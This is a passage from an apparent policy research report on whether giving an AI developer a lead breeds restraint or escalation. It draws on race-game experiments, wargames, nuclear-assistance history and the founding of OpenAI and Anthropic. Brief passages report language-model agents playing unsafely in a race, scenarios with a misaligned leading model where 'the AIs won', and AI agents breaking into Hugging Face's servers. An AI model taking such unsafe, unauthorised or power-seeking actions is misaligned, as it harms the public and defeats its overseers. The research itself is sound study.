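The evidence that a lead produces restraint is weaker. When both players had just moved safely, each step of lead multiplied the odds of an unsafe move by 0.74 (coefficient −0.296), which would lower a 50% chance to 43%. The *p*-value is 0.048, just below the usual 0.05 limit, when the analysis accounts for each player's first move. Without that adjustment, the coefficient is −0.238 and the *p*-value is 0.113.

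The effect of a lead also depended on what the player had just done. Adding up the coefficients for each combination of moves gives these results:

| Moves in the previous round | Change in the odds of an unsafe move for each step of lead |
|---|---|
| Both safe | × 0.74 |
| Own move safe, rival's unsafe | × 0.92 |
| Own move unsafe, rival's safe | × 1.19 |
| Both unsafe | × 1.23 |

As their lead grew, players who had just moved safely tended to play more safely, while those who had just moved unsafely tended to play less safely. The evidence that the two groups differ (*p* = 0.011) is stronger than the evidence for restraint. A single estimate for all four situations links a lead to slightly more unsafe play, but this result could easily be due to chance. The results are therefore mixed, and the experiment's title describes only part of them.

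The rules of the game probably explain much of the mixture. Every move is worth at least one step and an unsafe move adds half a step, so a player can get one step ahead only by making two more unsafe moves than its rival. The leaders in this experiment were therefore people who had already taken more risks. They had also raised their own chance of a setback, which gave them a reason to stop.

Unlike the experiment's leaders, a developer that receives chips from a sponsor did not have to cut corners to get ahead. It may be more careful than they were because the sponsor chose it for its caution, or less careful because it has not already taken risks and escaped the consequences. Fernández Domingos and Han did not assign any player a lead, so their data cannot separate the effect of being ahead from the effect of the habits that put a player there. They warn that their results are associations,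 not estimates of what one move causes.

In the game, also, only the winner risked a setback. A player who lost the race kept its small earnings from each round, so staying just behind a reckless rival could be safer than winning. Coming second would not protect a developer from a shared disaster. A shared risk might make followers more careful, since losing would no longer keep them safe, but it might also make the leader less cautious, since the leader would bear only part of the harm.

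Finally, the stakes were small. Participants received £2 for about 20 minutes and could earn a bonus of up to £5. People may take more risks with a few pounds than a board would with its company. But fear of bankruptcy or military defeat might make a real follower more reckless than the participants were.

### Language models in the same race

If developers leave some decisions to AI agents, those agents' behaviour will matter too. *Humans Are More Diverse*, published in August 2026, tested seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the same two-player game, with each model racing against copies of itself.

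In the first five rounds, people made unsafe moves 56% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 were fairly cautious, at 22% and 33%. GPT-5.4-nano was closest to people, at 54%.

Players differed widely in how they responded to risk, which the averages don't show. Claude Opus 5 moved unsafely almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Over the same range, Gemini 3 Flash's share of unsafe moves fell from 100% to 54%, while GPT-5-nano's stayed between 12% and 15%. People also varied much more among themselves. A clustering program found eleven common patterns of play. People showed all eleven, but every Claude Opus 5 player fell into one of two, both of which began with safe moves by both sides.

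The researchers then trained a separate statistical predictor for each kind of player, to see which facts about the race best predicted the next move. A rival's previous move carried 48% of the weight for people, 51% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 4% for GPT-5-nano. The high figure for Claude Sonnet 5 could mean that it retaliates as people do. It could also mean that two copies of the same model make the same move because they react alike to the same conditions. *Humans Are More Diverse* gives this second explanation for the similarly high figure for Claude Opus 5.

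Two of the OpenAI models also played 180 races with three, four or five players. In some further races, the researchers told the models how willing their company's executive was to take risks. GPT-5-nano made the following share of unsafe moves:

| Executive's attitude to risk | In first place or tied for it | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not stated | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| Cautious | 6% | 15% | 12% |
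| Moderate | 41% | 38% | 33% |
| Risk-seeking | 63% | 54% | 50% |

With no stated attitude to risk, the model was less safe when it was behind, as the escalation prediction suggests. With a risk-seeking executive, it was less safe when it was ahead, probably for the same reason as in the human experiment. Unsafe moves put players ahead, so the leading group includes more players that were already playing unsafely.

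The AI models' instructions affected their play more than their position in the race did. GPT-5.4-nano made at most 3% unsafe moves when its instructions described a cautious executive and at least 99% when they described a risk-seeking one, whatever its place in the race. Across the models tested this way, switching from the most cautious description to the most risk-seeking raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among human players, measured attitude to risk had almost no relationship with play. A sponsor worried about how a favoured developer's AI agents will use a lead might therefore learn more from the agents' instructions than from the length of the lead.

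Adding players had no consistent effect on the rate of unsafe moves. GPT-5-nano's rate rose from 16% with three players to 27% with four, then fell to 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano's stayed between 84% and 87%. The payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of players, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the number alone.

It is also uncertain whether the models understood the game. In a test of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the new position after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. This test did not cover the seven models in the main comparison. In another check, showing an AI player the correct arithmetic for each move raised its share of unsafe moves from 52% to 61%, although the rules stayed the same. A model's move may reflect the wording of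 its instructions or a mistake in arithmetic as much as its reaction to a rival.

### How a direct test could work

A direct test would use a similar race but randomly give one player in each pair a head start. An unsafe move gains half a step on a rival that moves safely. If the leader stayed safe, a follower would need 2 unsafe moves to cancel a head start of 1 step, 6 to cancel 3 steps and 12 to cancel 6. Only about a fifth of races last 12 rounds, so a 6-step lead would look very hard to close.

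The results would then differ depending on which of the opposing predictions is right. If a lead produces restraint, players given a head start should move more safely as it grows. If followers take risks when close and give up when far behind, they should often play unsafely when the head start is 1 or 3 steps and rarely when it is 6. Pairs that start level would show how similar people behave without a transfer.

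First moves would provide the cleanest comparison, because the players would not yet be responding to each other's moves. Comparing whole races would still show the total effect of the head start, but not whether it came mainly from the leader or the follower. To find out, researchers could have some participants play against a computer that makes a fixed series of moves. *Humans Are More Diverse* suggests the related step of randomising players' past moves before comparing players in different positions.

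A head start represents a transfer that is already complete. Researchers could represent a continuing supply of chips by making each of the favoured player's moves worth more steps, and an export ban by making each of its rival's moves worth fewer. They could set these values so that the supply and the ban produced the same gap. They could also tell some trailing players that a sponsor had deliberately held them back, and others that the gap was due to luck. If the first group took more risks, this would support the suspicion that a transfer can raise enmity.

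The setback would have to harm both players. In one version only the winner could cause it, and in another either player could, because the formal models' results differ between the two cases. Players would also need the option of quitting for a small payment, so that a follower could drop out. The researchers should record each side's caution, the speed of the race and the total chance of a setback separately, since one can rise while another falls.

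Experimenters can assign unequal strengths to the players, as one set of AI simulations has done. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes 21 simulated nuclear crises played by three language models. One side had better technology and the other had stronger conventional forces. But the conventionally stronger side also had leaders with a greater tolerance for risk, so either that or its strength could explain a difference in behaviour. To test the effect of a transfer, an experiment would have to change only the strength.

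Language models would make such a test easy to repeat. *Humans Are More Diverse* already stops a race at a recorded point, asks a model for a new move and prevents its answer from affecting later rounds. Researchers could use this method to show the same model histories that differ only in the head start. The results would show only how AI agents respond to a lead.

### What players do in strategy exercises

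Strategy exercises let players negotiate, spy, regulate companies or attack, instead of only choosing between a safe and an unsafe move. Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game in which players represent the United States, China and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Over four years and 43 games, its facilitators found that races tended to be destabilising and that cooperation between countries was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Players often reached international agreements but repeatedly struggled to make them robust.

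The facilitators also emphasise cybersecurity and sudden crises, either of which could change the course of a game. Both make a lead less useful for safety, because a leader that expects a rival to steal its model, or a crisis to reverse its advantage, has less reason to count on having time for safety work. However, these lessons rest largely on the facilitators' experience of running the games. Teams pulled ahead through their own decisions and the facilitators' rulings, so the games have the same problem as the experiment with pairs.

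RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners. One scenario, Two Moonshots, comes close to changing who is ahead. Girven describes its two crises: China announces a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within twelve months, and an American company claims that it has already succeeded and appeals to Washington. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six sessions in which players acted as a committee of the US National Security Council.

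The second announcement suggests that a country worried about falling behind may now be in the lead. If the players became more willing to regulate or negotiate after hearing it, that would be modest evidence for the restraint prediction. If they wanted the company to press on, that would support the opposing view that officials treat a lead as something to protect. But having just discussed a Chinese challenge may affect how players see the company's success. A stronger design would give separate groups different versions, with the American company level with China, one month ahead or a year ahead. A sponsor also needs to know how Chinese officials would respond, which a committee of Americans cannot show.

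The AI Futures Project has varied the size of the lead in written scenarios rather than games. Its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, had one dominant company. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives the leading American company two strong rivals only one month behind. The scenarios also differ in what happens when the leader discovers that its best model is misaligned. Because the group decides how each company reacts, the scenarios can show that a sequence of events is conceivable, but not how often people would choose it.

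In the group's tabletop games, people again made these decisions. Two of the games differed in which country's government was worried about AI. The first resembled AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a recommended plan in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In that game, a deeply worried American government led an international agreement to pause, and the human players won easily. In the second, the Chinese government was the worried one, other players behaved as they expected their real counterparts to, and the AIs won easily.

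A participant in both games thought that bargaining power explained the difference. When the United States proposed a pause, it could otherwise have carried on and probably won the race, so China would accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. China had nothing to offer when it was the one that wanted a pause and the leader did not share its fear. This is consistent with Anthropic's argument that safety talks go best when the United States is ahead, but only if the leader wants to slow down. It also suggests that making a cautious follower somewhat stronger may achieve little if the leader is determined to continue.

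Two games are weak evidence for such a general claim. The second game began only about nine months before superintelligence, which gave China little time to catch up or build a coalition. Someone else involved thought China could have played more aggressively. With an earlier start or more aggressive play, the same gap in compute might have produced a different result.

### Role-play and the facilitator's influence

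Role-play may also be a poor guide to whether a rival will attack, because players know that nobody will die and may find a crisis more interesting than cautious diplomacy. Players do sometimes respond as theories of preventive war predict, and in one AI Futures game missile strikes destroyed data centres. Experienced officials might be more restrained, or they might avoid suggesting an attack in front of colleagues even if they would consider one in private. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, recommends an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China's AI development.

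The facilitator's rulings can matter as much as the players' choices. Suppose a follower tries to sabotage the leader's data centre. The leader may agree to a pause if the facilitator rules that the attack succeeds, but may retaliate if the ruling is that it fails. An observer could then conclude that a long lead encourages either cooperation or war, when the result depended on the facilitator's judgement about computer security.

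Comparing the final results of two games doesn't isolate the effect of such a ruling, because players respond to it and their later moves differ too. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) compares methods of judging an exercise, using a test case about a July 2026 incident in which AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It gives every player a fixed script, so the moves stay the same whichever method decides the outcomes, and the effect of the rulings can be isolated. But scripted players can't react to a rival, and a study of transfers needs to observe those reactions.

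Organisers could reduce the problem without scripts. They could decide before play begins how likely common actions are to succeed, assign each group a short or long lead at random, and have someone who doesn't know the purpose of the comparison make the remaining rulings. The players' first decisions, made before any ruling, would show their immediate response to the lead. Comparing final results would require many games, since one unlucky attack can decide a session, but a programme that has already run hundreds of simulations could plausibly run enough.

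## Nuclear assistance, arms transfers and alliances: what happened when states strengthened a partner

For decades, governments have strengthened other states with nuclear technology, weapons and promises of defence. These governments had far more to lose than the players in an experiment or exercise, and their partners and rivals had years to respond. Suppliers sometimes gained influence over the states they helped, mainly when the recipient still needed something from them.

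### Britain, from the 1946 cut-off to the 1958 agreement

British scientists worked on the Manhattan Project, and Roosevelt and Churchill agreed during the war that their countries would keep sharing atomic research. Congress knew little about these promises. Its Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 stopped the government from giving weapons information to any other country, including Britain.

This denial did not stop the British programme. In January 1947 a small group of ministers secretly decided to build a bomb, partly to avoid depending on the United States. Britain tested an atomic bomb in October 1952 and its first successful hydrogen bomb in November 1957. Working alone and in a hurry may have made Britain less careful. To produce material for the hydrogen bomb quickly, engineers ran the Windscale reactors with smaller safety margins. In October 1957 one of the reactors caught fire and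 spread radioactive material over England and beyond.

In the same month, the launch of Sputnik made American leaders keener to pool scientific work with allies. Congress amended the law in July 1958 to let the government share weapon designs with an ally that had already made "substantial progress", a condition that only Britain met. Under the Mutual Defence Agreement, signed on 3 July, the two countries exchanged designs and Britain could buy a submarine reactor and its fuel. A 1959 amendment extended the agreement to nuclear materials and the non-nuclear parts of weapons.

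Britain promised not to pass the information to other countries without American consent, but it did not give the United States a veto over the use of British warheads. American influence came mostly from Britain's growing dependence on the United States. In 1960 Britain cancelled its own long-range missile, Blue Streak, and planned to buy the American Skybolt. When President Kennedy cancelled Skybolt in 1962, Britain had no replacement. Kennedy offered Polaris missiles, and Prime Minister Macmillan agreed to assign the submarines carrying them to NATO, except when Britain's supreme national interests were at stake.

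Britain joined a pause in nuclear testing in late 1958 and the partial test ban treaty of 1963. American weapon designs made this easier because they reduced the number of tests Britain needed. Britain depended on the United States but still refused to send troops to Vietnam. The United States also had influence over Britain before it shared the designs. In 1956, Britain abandoned its invasion of Egypt after the United States refused to support the pound.

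The Soviet Union did not attack in response. It already faced a much larger American arsenal, so a stronger Britain barely changed the balance of power. Some of the resentment came from France, an ally to which the United States refused similar help. France tested its own bomb in February 1960 and left NATO's integrated command in 1966. The French programme was older than the Anglo-American agreement, but the exclusion probably strengthened President de Gaulle's case for independence.

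### Soviet aid to China and its withdrawal

The Soviet Union began helping China with uranium prospecting and a research reactor in 1955. In October 1957 it promised much more, including a prototype atomic bomb. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) dates the most sensitive assistance to 1958–1960, when the Soviet Union trained Chinese technicians and supplied key parts for a uranium-enrichment plant at Lanzhou and plutonium-reprocessing facilities at Jiuquan. One motive for this assistance was fear that the United States would attack China after the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958.

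Soviet leaders had little control over China beyond their ability to stop deliveries. Mao saw their 1958 proposal for a joint submarine fleet as an attempt to control China's armed forces. A few weeks later, China began shelling islands held by Taiwan without warning Khrushchev, who had just visited Beijing. Both governments regarded the United States as an enemy, but they disagreed about how much risk of war to accept.

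In June 1959 the Soviet leadership told China that it would not deliver the prototype, citing its talks with Western governments on a test ban. The Soviet Union recalled its advisers in the summer of 1960, but most of the equipment for Lanzhou had already arrived, and Chinese engineers finished the plant themselves. China code-named the project 596, after the year and month of the refusal, and tested a uranium bomb on 16 October 1964.

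The withdrawal probably delayed China's programme, but it also ended Soviet influence over it. The United States considered attacking Chinese nuclear sites and in 1963 sounded out Khrushchev about joint action, without success. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked strike. In 1969, after fighting on the Chinese border, Soviet officials hinted at an attack on the programme their country had helped to build. China's test also strengthened Indian supporters of a bomb, and India carried out its own nuclear explosion in 1974.

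Recipients could also pass the technology on. As Kroenig recounts, China gave Pakistan highly enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a weapon design between 1981 and 1986. Between 1987 and 2002, Pakistan and its scientist A. Q. Khan distributed sensitive technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A supplier's judgement about whom to trust was therefore of limited value once the recipient could become a supplier too.

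### How much assistance raises the chance of a bomb

Kroenig compared 156 countries between 1945 and 2000 to measure the effect of sensitive nuclear assistance. He counted assistance as sensitive if it included help with weapon design, a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or help in building enrichment or reprocessing plants. Twelve countries received such assistance. Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in this period, and three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive assistance.

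After accounting for differences such as wealth, industry, rivalries and alliances, Kroenig estimates that recipients of nuclear assistance were about 8.1 times as likely as other states to acquire nuclear weapons in a given year. Among the 18 countries with a weapons programme, recipients were about 4.4 times as likely to succeed. The result held when Kroenig left out China, Israel or Pakistan. The estimates are imprecise because so few countries acquired the bomb. Their standard errors imply 95% ranges of roughly 2.3 to 28 times for all countries and 1.1 to 17 times for those with weapons programmes.

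Civilian help may have a similar effect. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) uses data on civilian nuclear cooperation agreements and finds that even training scientists or providing research or power reactors makes states more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually acquire them. In *Atomic Assistance*, Fuhrmann argues that suppliers usually offer this help to improve relations with allies, limit their adversaries' influence or secure access to oil. One of the book's cases is American aid to Iran, which ran from 1957 until 1979, when a revolution replaced a friendly government with a hostile one.

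In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) disputes the link between nuclear energy and weapons. Miller counts power reactors instead of agreements because more than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed nuclear power agreements but never began building a reactor. The table shows how often countries started a weapons programme between 1954 and 2000. The numbers of programmes are calculated from Miller's published rates.

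| Country's position in a given year | Years observed across all countries | Weapons programmes started | Annual chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No power reactor operating or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |

The difference between the first two rows mostly disappears after Miller accounts for wealth and industry. Countries with a reactor operating or under construction still have 40% higher odds of starting a weapons programme, but chance could easily explain this. Industrial capacity multiplies the odds by about seven. Among countries seeking a bomb, energy programmes also made little difference to success. Four of the nine that had an energy programme at the time acquired a bomb, compared with three of the eight that had none.

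Miller could have missed a moderate effect because the data included only 15 weapons programmes. The three researchers also measured different kinds of help, which makes their findings easier to reconcile. The states Kroenig studied received the hardest parts of a bomb programme, while those Miller studied received power stations, which also exposed them to inspection and often left them reliant on foreign fuel.

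### Why the choice of recipient can mislead

Suppliers do not choose recipients at random, so recipients might have behaved differently from other states even without help. Suppose assistance has no effect, and the chance of acquiring a bomb is 40% for ambitious states and 1% for others. If 6 of 12 recipients are ambitious but only 12 of 144 other states are, about 20% of recipients will acquire a bomb, compared with 4% of the others. A researcher who ignored ambition would conclude that assistance made a bomb nearly five times as likely.

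In Kroenig's data, recipients of nuclear assistance had at least one long-running rival in 76% of the years observed, compared with 27% for other countries. They also passed the threshold for industrial capacity in 75% of those years, compared with 23%. Kroenig therefore matched recipients with non-recipients that were similar in these and other respects. With this matching, the estimated increase in risk grew to more than 1,200%, so the measured differences do not explain the result.

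But matching cannot remove unmeasured differences, such as how badly a leader wants a bomb. Comparing only states with weapons programmes deals with part of this problem, and it reduces the estimated effect by about half. Even among these states, some may have been more determined or more competent than others, and suppliers may have considered this when choosing whom to help.

Selection can also make a supplier look more influential than it is. A cautious government may help only partners that already share its aims, then take credit for behaviour that would have happened anyway. Britain is an obvious example. A sponsor that chooses an AI developer for its caution will find it just as hard to tell whether its support made a difference.

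### The Non-Proliferation Treaty: technology in return for restraint

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, made such an exchange explicit. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the states with nuclear weapons promised to pursue disarmament. The treaty has no rule that keeps the technical gap constant, unlike the pact Stafford and Trager propose for AI.

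Nuclear weapons have spread more slowly than many people feared. In 1963 Kennedy warned that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s, but more than half a century later there are nine. Miller lists 28 countries, including Japan and Sweden, that had nuclear energy programmes and did not pursue weapons between 1945 and 2009.

Miller suggests that energy programmes discourage weapons in two ways. Foreign purchases and visible reactors make a secret weapons programme easier to detect, and sanctions can cut off the fuel and parts that a country's power stations need. At the time of Miller's study, 31 countries operated nuclear energy programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. Eleven of those 12 belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members attach non-proliferation conditions to exports. In 1978 the United States began requiring inspections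 at all of a customer's nuclear facilities, and the group did the same in 1992.

The treaty has also had serious failures. North Korea joined in 1985 but did not tell inspectors about its reactors until 1992. By then it had probably produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs. Iraq was a member while it secretly developed enrichment technology in the 1980s. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. The treaty also gives a state a legitimate reason to acquire enrichment or reprocessing plants, which can bring it close to a bomb without openly breaking the treaty.

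The treaty's effect is hard to isolate because states that did not want nuclear weapons gave up the least by joining. Some members also had the protection of a nuclear-armed ally, which gave them another reason not to build a bomb. In one of Kroenig's models, a defence pact with a nuclear-armed state lowers the risk of acquiring a bomb by about 83%, though the result is only borderline statistically significant. Japan's restraint may therefore owe more to American protection than to access to reactors.

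The evidence is stronger for conditional supply, backed by inspections that can trigger its loss, than for the rest of the bargain. Unconditional help with the most sensitive technology works against the bargain. Some later American agreements therefore offer reactors but exclude the dangerous steps. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* describes agreements that require the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan to give up making nuclear fuel.

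### Whether weapons make recipients and rivals more aggressive

Kinsella and Tillema (1995) studied conventional arms transfers and armed interventions in the Middle East between 1948 and 1991. American weapons for Israel appear to have reduced aggression by both Israel and its Arab rivals, whereas Soviet transfers had the opposite effect. They attribute the Soviet result more to the Soviet Union's inability to restrain the states it armed than to Soviet encouragement of war.

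The recipients' aims may also matter. Kinsella finds in *Stability and Instability in Third World Security Complexes* that arms transfers almost uniformly contributed to later instability in the regions studied, but that American and Soviet weapons often had different effects. The effects may have differed because some recipients wanted to defend the existing distribution of territory and power while others wanted to change it.

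Arms transfers can both strengthen a recipient and make it dependent on its supplier. In *Arms Transfer Dependence and Foreign Policy Conflict* (1998), Kinsella examined these two effects separately in nine rival states. Weapons encouraged some recipients to behave more aggressively, while dependence restrained them because the supplier might cut deliveries during a crisis. The effects were modest, at about 5% to 25% of a state's average level of conflict. They also may not apply widely, since only 12 of the 86 arms importers in a broader comparison show both.

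A rival may act before the new weapons are ready. In September 1955 Egypt announced a large purchase of Soviet-designed arms through Czechoslovakia. In response, Israel obtained more weapons from France, and in October 1956 it attacked Egypt as part of a joint plan with Britain and France. Historians commonly say that Israel wanted to strike before Egypt had mastered its new equipment, though it also wanted to end cross-border raids and reopen a shipping route. Israel's attack resembles the one that the commitment problem predicts.

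Selection affects these studies too, since states often buy weapons because they expect to fight. *Transmission of Violence through Arms Trade Networks* (2021) addresses this by studying small arms that flow to other wars when a civil war ends, because the timing depends largely on events outside the importing country. A 1% increase in a country's arms imports leads to about two more battle deaths a year. This is stronger evidence of causation than a simple comparison, but it shows that weapons intensify existing wars, not that they start new ones.

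Pamp and colleagues, quoted by the Cato Institute, find that arms imports make civil conflict more likely where other conditions already favour it, but are not a basic cause. Similarly, a sponsor's support may do the most harm when relations between the favoured actor and its rivals are already bad.

### When an ally restrains and when it emboldens

An alliance can strengthen a state without giving it any equipment. The promise of help may deter the state's enemies, but it may also produce *moral hazard*, in which the state takes more risks because its ally will bear some of the harm.

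The wording of the promise affects which of these happens. *Unpacking Alliances* (Benson 2011) classifies alliances between 1816 and 2000 by their purpose and by what would oblige a member to help. When members promise to help only if an enemy attacks first, an outsider is 18% less likely to start a conflict with one of them. In the most dangerous alliances, which aim to force a change and promise help under any circumstances, members are 249% more likely to start a conflict. The 1939 Pact of Steel between Germany and Italy is an example. Only about a tenth of military alliances are of this kind, and their members may already have been planning aggression when they signed.

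*Ally provocateur* (Benson, Bentley and Ray, 2013) examines how defensive promises affect the states that receive them. It uses data from the same period to compare states that had publicly said they wanted to change the status quo with states that had not. An unconditional promise here is a pledge to defend a state even if its enemy does not attack first. The table shows how often a state started a dispute with a particular rival in a given year by threatening, displaying or using force.

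| State's aims | With an unconditional promise | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to change the status quo | 109 of 159 cases (69%) | 1,505 of 3,067 cases (49%) |
| Does not | 21 of 10,294 cases (0.2%) | 564 of 174,806 cases (0.3%) |

An unconditional promise is therefore associated with more aggression only among states that already wanted change. After accounting for other differences, the coefficients imply that an unconditional promise multiplies the odds that such a state starts a dispute by about 1.9, compared with about 1.1 for a conditional promise. The state's own aims matter far more than either kind of promise. But the gap between the rows is probably exaggerated, because researchers are more likely to record a state's demands when a dispute has drawn attention to them.

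Governments also consider the likely consequences when they write these promises. Benson and colleagues note that a government may knowingly accept some moral hazard when a threat is close or when it shares its ally's goals. If so, some of the disputes would have happened regardless of the treaty's terms.

An ally can also use its support to restrain a partner. In *To Concede or to Resist?*, Fang, Johnson and Leeds (2014) examine a state that faces a demand from a rival and has an ally that would prefer a settlement. The ally can advise the state to make concessions. If the state values the alliance, it has more reason to accept this advice, because refusing might cost it the ally's support. An unconditional promise of help would therefore weaken the ally's influence.

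Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay show in *Inducing Deterrence through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts* that moral hazard, here a protected state's greater willingness to fight back, can itself discourage attackers. This may help a government that wants only to defend its partner, but it is less useful against a shared disaster risk, because a bolder partner could cause the disaster without any attack. Benson and Smith (2021) point out that a new alliance can also shift power enough to tempt the state it is aimed at into a preventive war.

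### When a supplier keeps its influence

The clearest difference between the British and Chinese cases is that Britain stayed dependent on its supplier. It still needed American missiles and other technology after 1958. China needed a few plants and the knowledge to run them, and by 1960 it had enough of both to finish without more help. A supplier therefore has the most influence over a one-off transfer before delivery, while continuing to supply fuel or spare parts can preserve it for decades.

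A supplier gains influence from a recipient's dependence only if its threat to withdraw is credible. According to Miller, the United States had influence over both suppliers and buyers in the 1970s, and it wholly or partly succeeded in blocking or tightening controls on exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. A threat to withdraw is weaker when the recipient can find another supplier, or when the original supplier needs the recipient too much to punish it.

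Kroenig's research on why states provide sensitive nuclear assistance suggests that they are more likely to help a country that shares an enemy with them, and less likely to help one over which they have a large advantage in power. The suppliers most willing to transfer dangerous technology may therefore often be poorly placed to control its use. Sharing an enemy also doesn't ensure that two states share aims, as the Soviet Union learned after helping China.

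Visibility has more mixed effects. France secretly built a reactor and a reprocessing plant for Israel and gave it a weapon design. By the time American intelligence understood the programme, the United States had few ways to stop it. Secrecy reduced the chance for rivals to attack, but also for other governments to obtain commitments from Israel. Inspections do not guarantee safety from attack. A commentary on Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* notes that many of the programmes states had targeted were officially peaceful and under IAEA safeguards.

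An attack can also make a programme harder to detect. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq acquired enrichment technology largely without other countries' knowledge. Miller judges that Iraq was probably only a few years from a basic nuclear weapon when the 1991 Gulf War led to the end of the programme. Visibility therefore seems to encourage restraint only if rivals believe what they see and the recipient expects that being open will protect it.

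### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Software is much easier to copy than a nuclear plant. China needed four years to test a bomb after Soviet advisers left, even though most of the enrichment equipment was in place. A developer that receives the full files of an AI model can run it almost immediately, modify it and pass it on. The supplier cannot take back the copies or tell how many there are. In this respect, a model resembles a weapon design that needs no scarce uranium, though the recipient still needs chips to run it.

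Other AI transfers fit the nuclear record better. A supplier that lets a partner use a model on the supplier's computers can end access at any time, much as a fuel supplier can stop deliveries, although remote access still exposes the supplier to distillation. Chips fall in between, because they keep working after a dispute but the owner will need newer ones to keep up. These differences suggest that the form of an AI transfer could affect the supplier's influence as much as the size of the transfer does.

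Nuclear material is also easier to inspect than hidden improvements in training methods, because inspectors can measure uranium and plutonium and know roughly how much a bomb requires. Civilian and dangerous uses are harder to separate in AI, since the same general-purpose model may write business software and help build its own successor. A promise to use AI only for peaceful purposes would be difficult to define and even harder to check.

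The greatest weakness of this record is that most of it measures a different kind of restraint. Researchers have counted states that built bombs or started fights, whereas an AI developer could do neither and still cause a disaster by working too fast. Windscale is a closer parallel because an isolated programme under pressure accepted more technical risk, but it was a single accident with several causes. It gives a sponsor some reason to worry that denying a rival help could weaken the rival's safety practices, and little basis for estimating by how much.

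## AI companies founded or funded as the responsible competitor

OpenAI was started because its founders did not want Google to build advanced AI alone, and Anthropic was started because its founders did not trust OpenAI to build it safely. Both groups believed that a careful developer could improve its rivals' conduct only by competing with them on equally capable models. Their histories offer some evidence that such a company can spread safety procedures, and stronger evidence that it leads rivals to develop AI faster.

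### OpenAI, the alternative to Google

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk to propose a new AI laboratory. Altman thought people would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI made public both this email and a 2017 message in which another OpenAI founder, Ilya Sutskever, recalled Musk's fear that the head of Google's DeepMind laboratory might use AGI to become a dictator. Sutskever used the same reasoning to oppose giving Musk control of OpenAI.

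OpenAI launched in December 2015 as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges. Its founders said it would not need to make money and would encourage its researchers to publish. Funders who worried about AI risk saw a chance to influence OpenAI. In 2017 it received $30 million from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation whose executive director joined OpenAI's board.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI because advocating safety would not be enough. It also promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A company that kept this promise when it was behind would leave the race at its most dangerous point. But OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival was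 careful and close enough, and a company that considers itself the most responsible will rarely conclude that a rival qualifies.

The closest thing to a test came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Sutskever later testified in Musk's lawsuit that the directors had discussed a merger with Anthropic, but the companies did not merge. Microsoft offered to hire OpenAI's staff, nearly all of whom threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days.

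By then OpenAI depended on Microsoft. Its founders had realised that competing with Google would cost billions of dollars a year, far more than donors would give, so they set up a profit-making arm in 2019. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and much more later, and it supplied the compute for each new model. Like a supplier of reactor fuel, Microsoft could withhold something OpenAI continued to need, whereas the donors had already handed over their money, much as the Soviet Union had already delivered its enrichment equipment to China.

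OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google had comparable chatbots but had kept them from the public, partly because their mistakes could damage its reputation. The New York Times reported that Google's managers declared a "code red" within weeks. In February 2023 Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, and Microsoft launched one the next day. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told an interviewer that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google dance.

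Without OpenAI, Google would probably still have released a chatbot, but later. Its researchers had published the transformer, the design behind these models, in 2017, and other start-ups were building on it. Releasing a product earlier also doesn't bring dangerous AI forward by the same amount, because research continues in private whether or not the public can use the results. ChatGPT also alerted governments as well as investors. Without it, investors might have had longer to race unnoticed. Still, OpenAI's founders had wanted to protect the world from a Google monopoly, and the company's best-documented effect on Google was to make it less cautious about releasing models.

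### Anthropic, the alternative to OpenAI

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites former employees who said the group left mainly because it felt OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and because it did not trust them with such a powerful technology. Personal conflicts also played a part.

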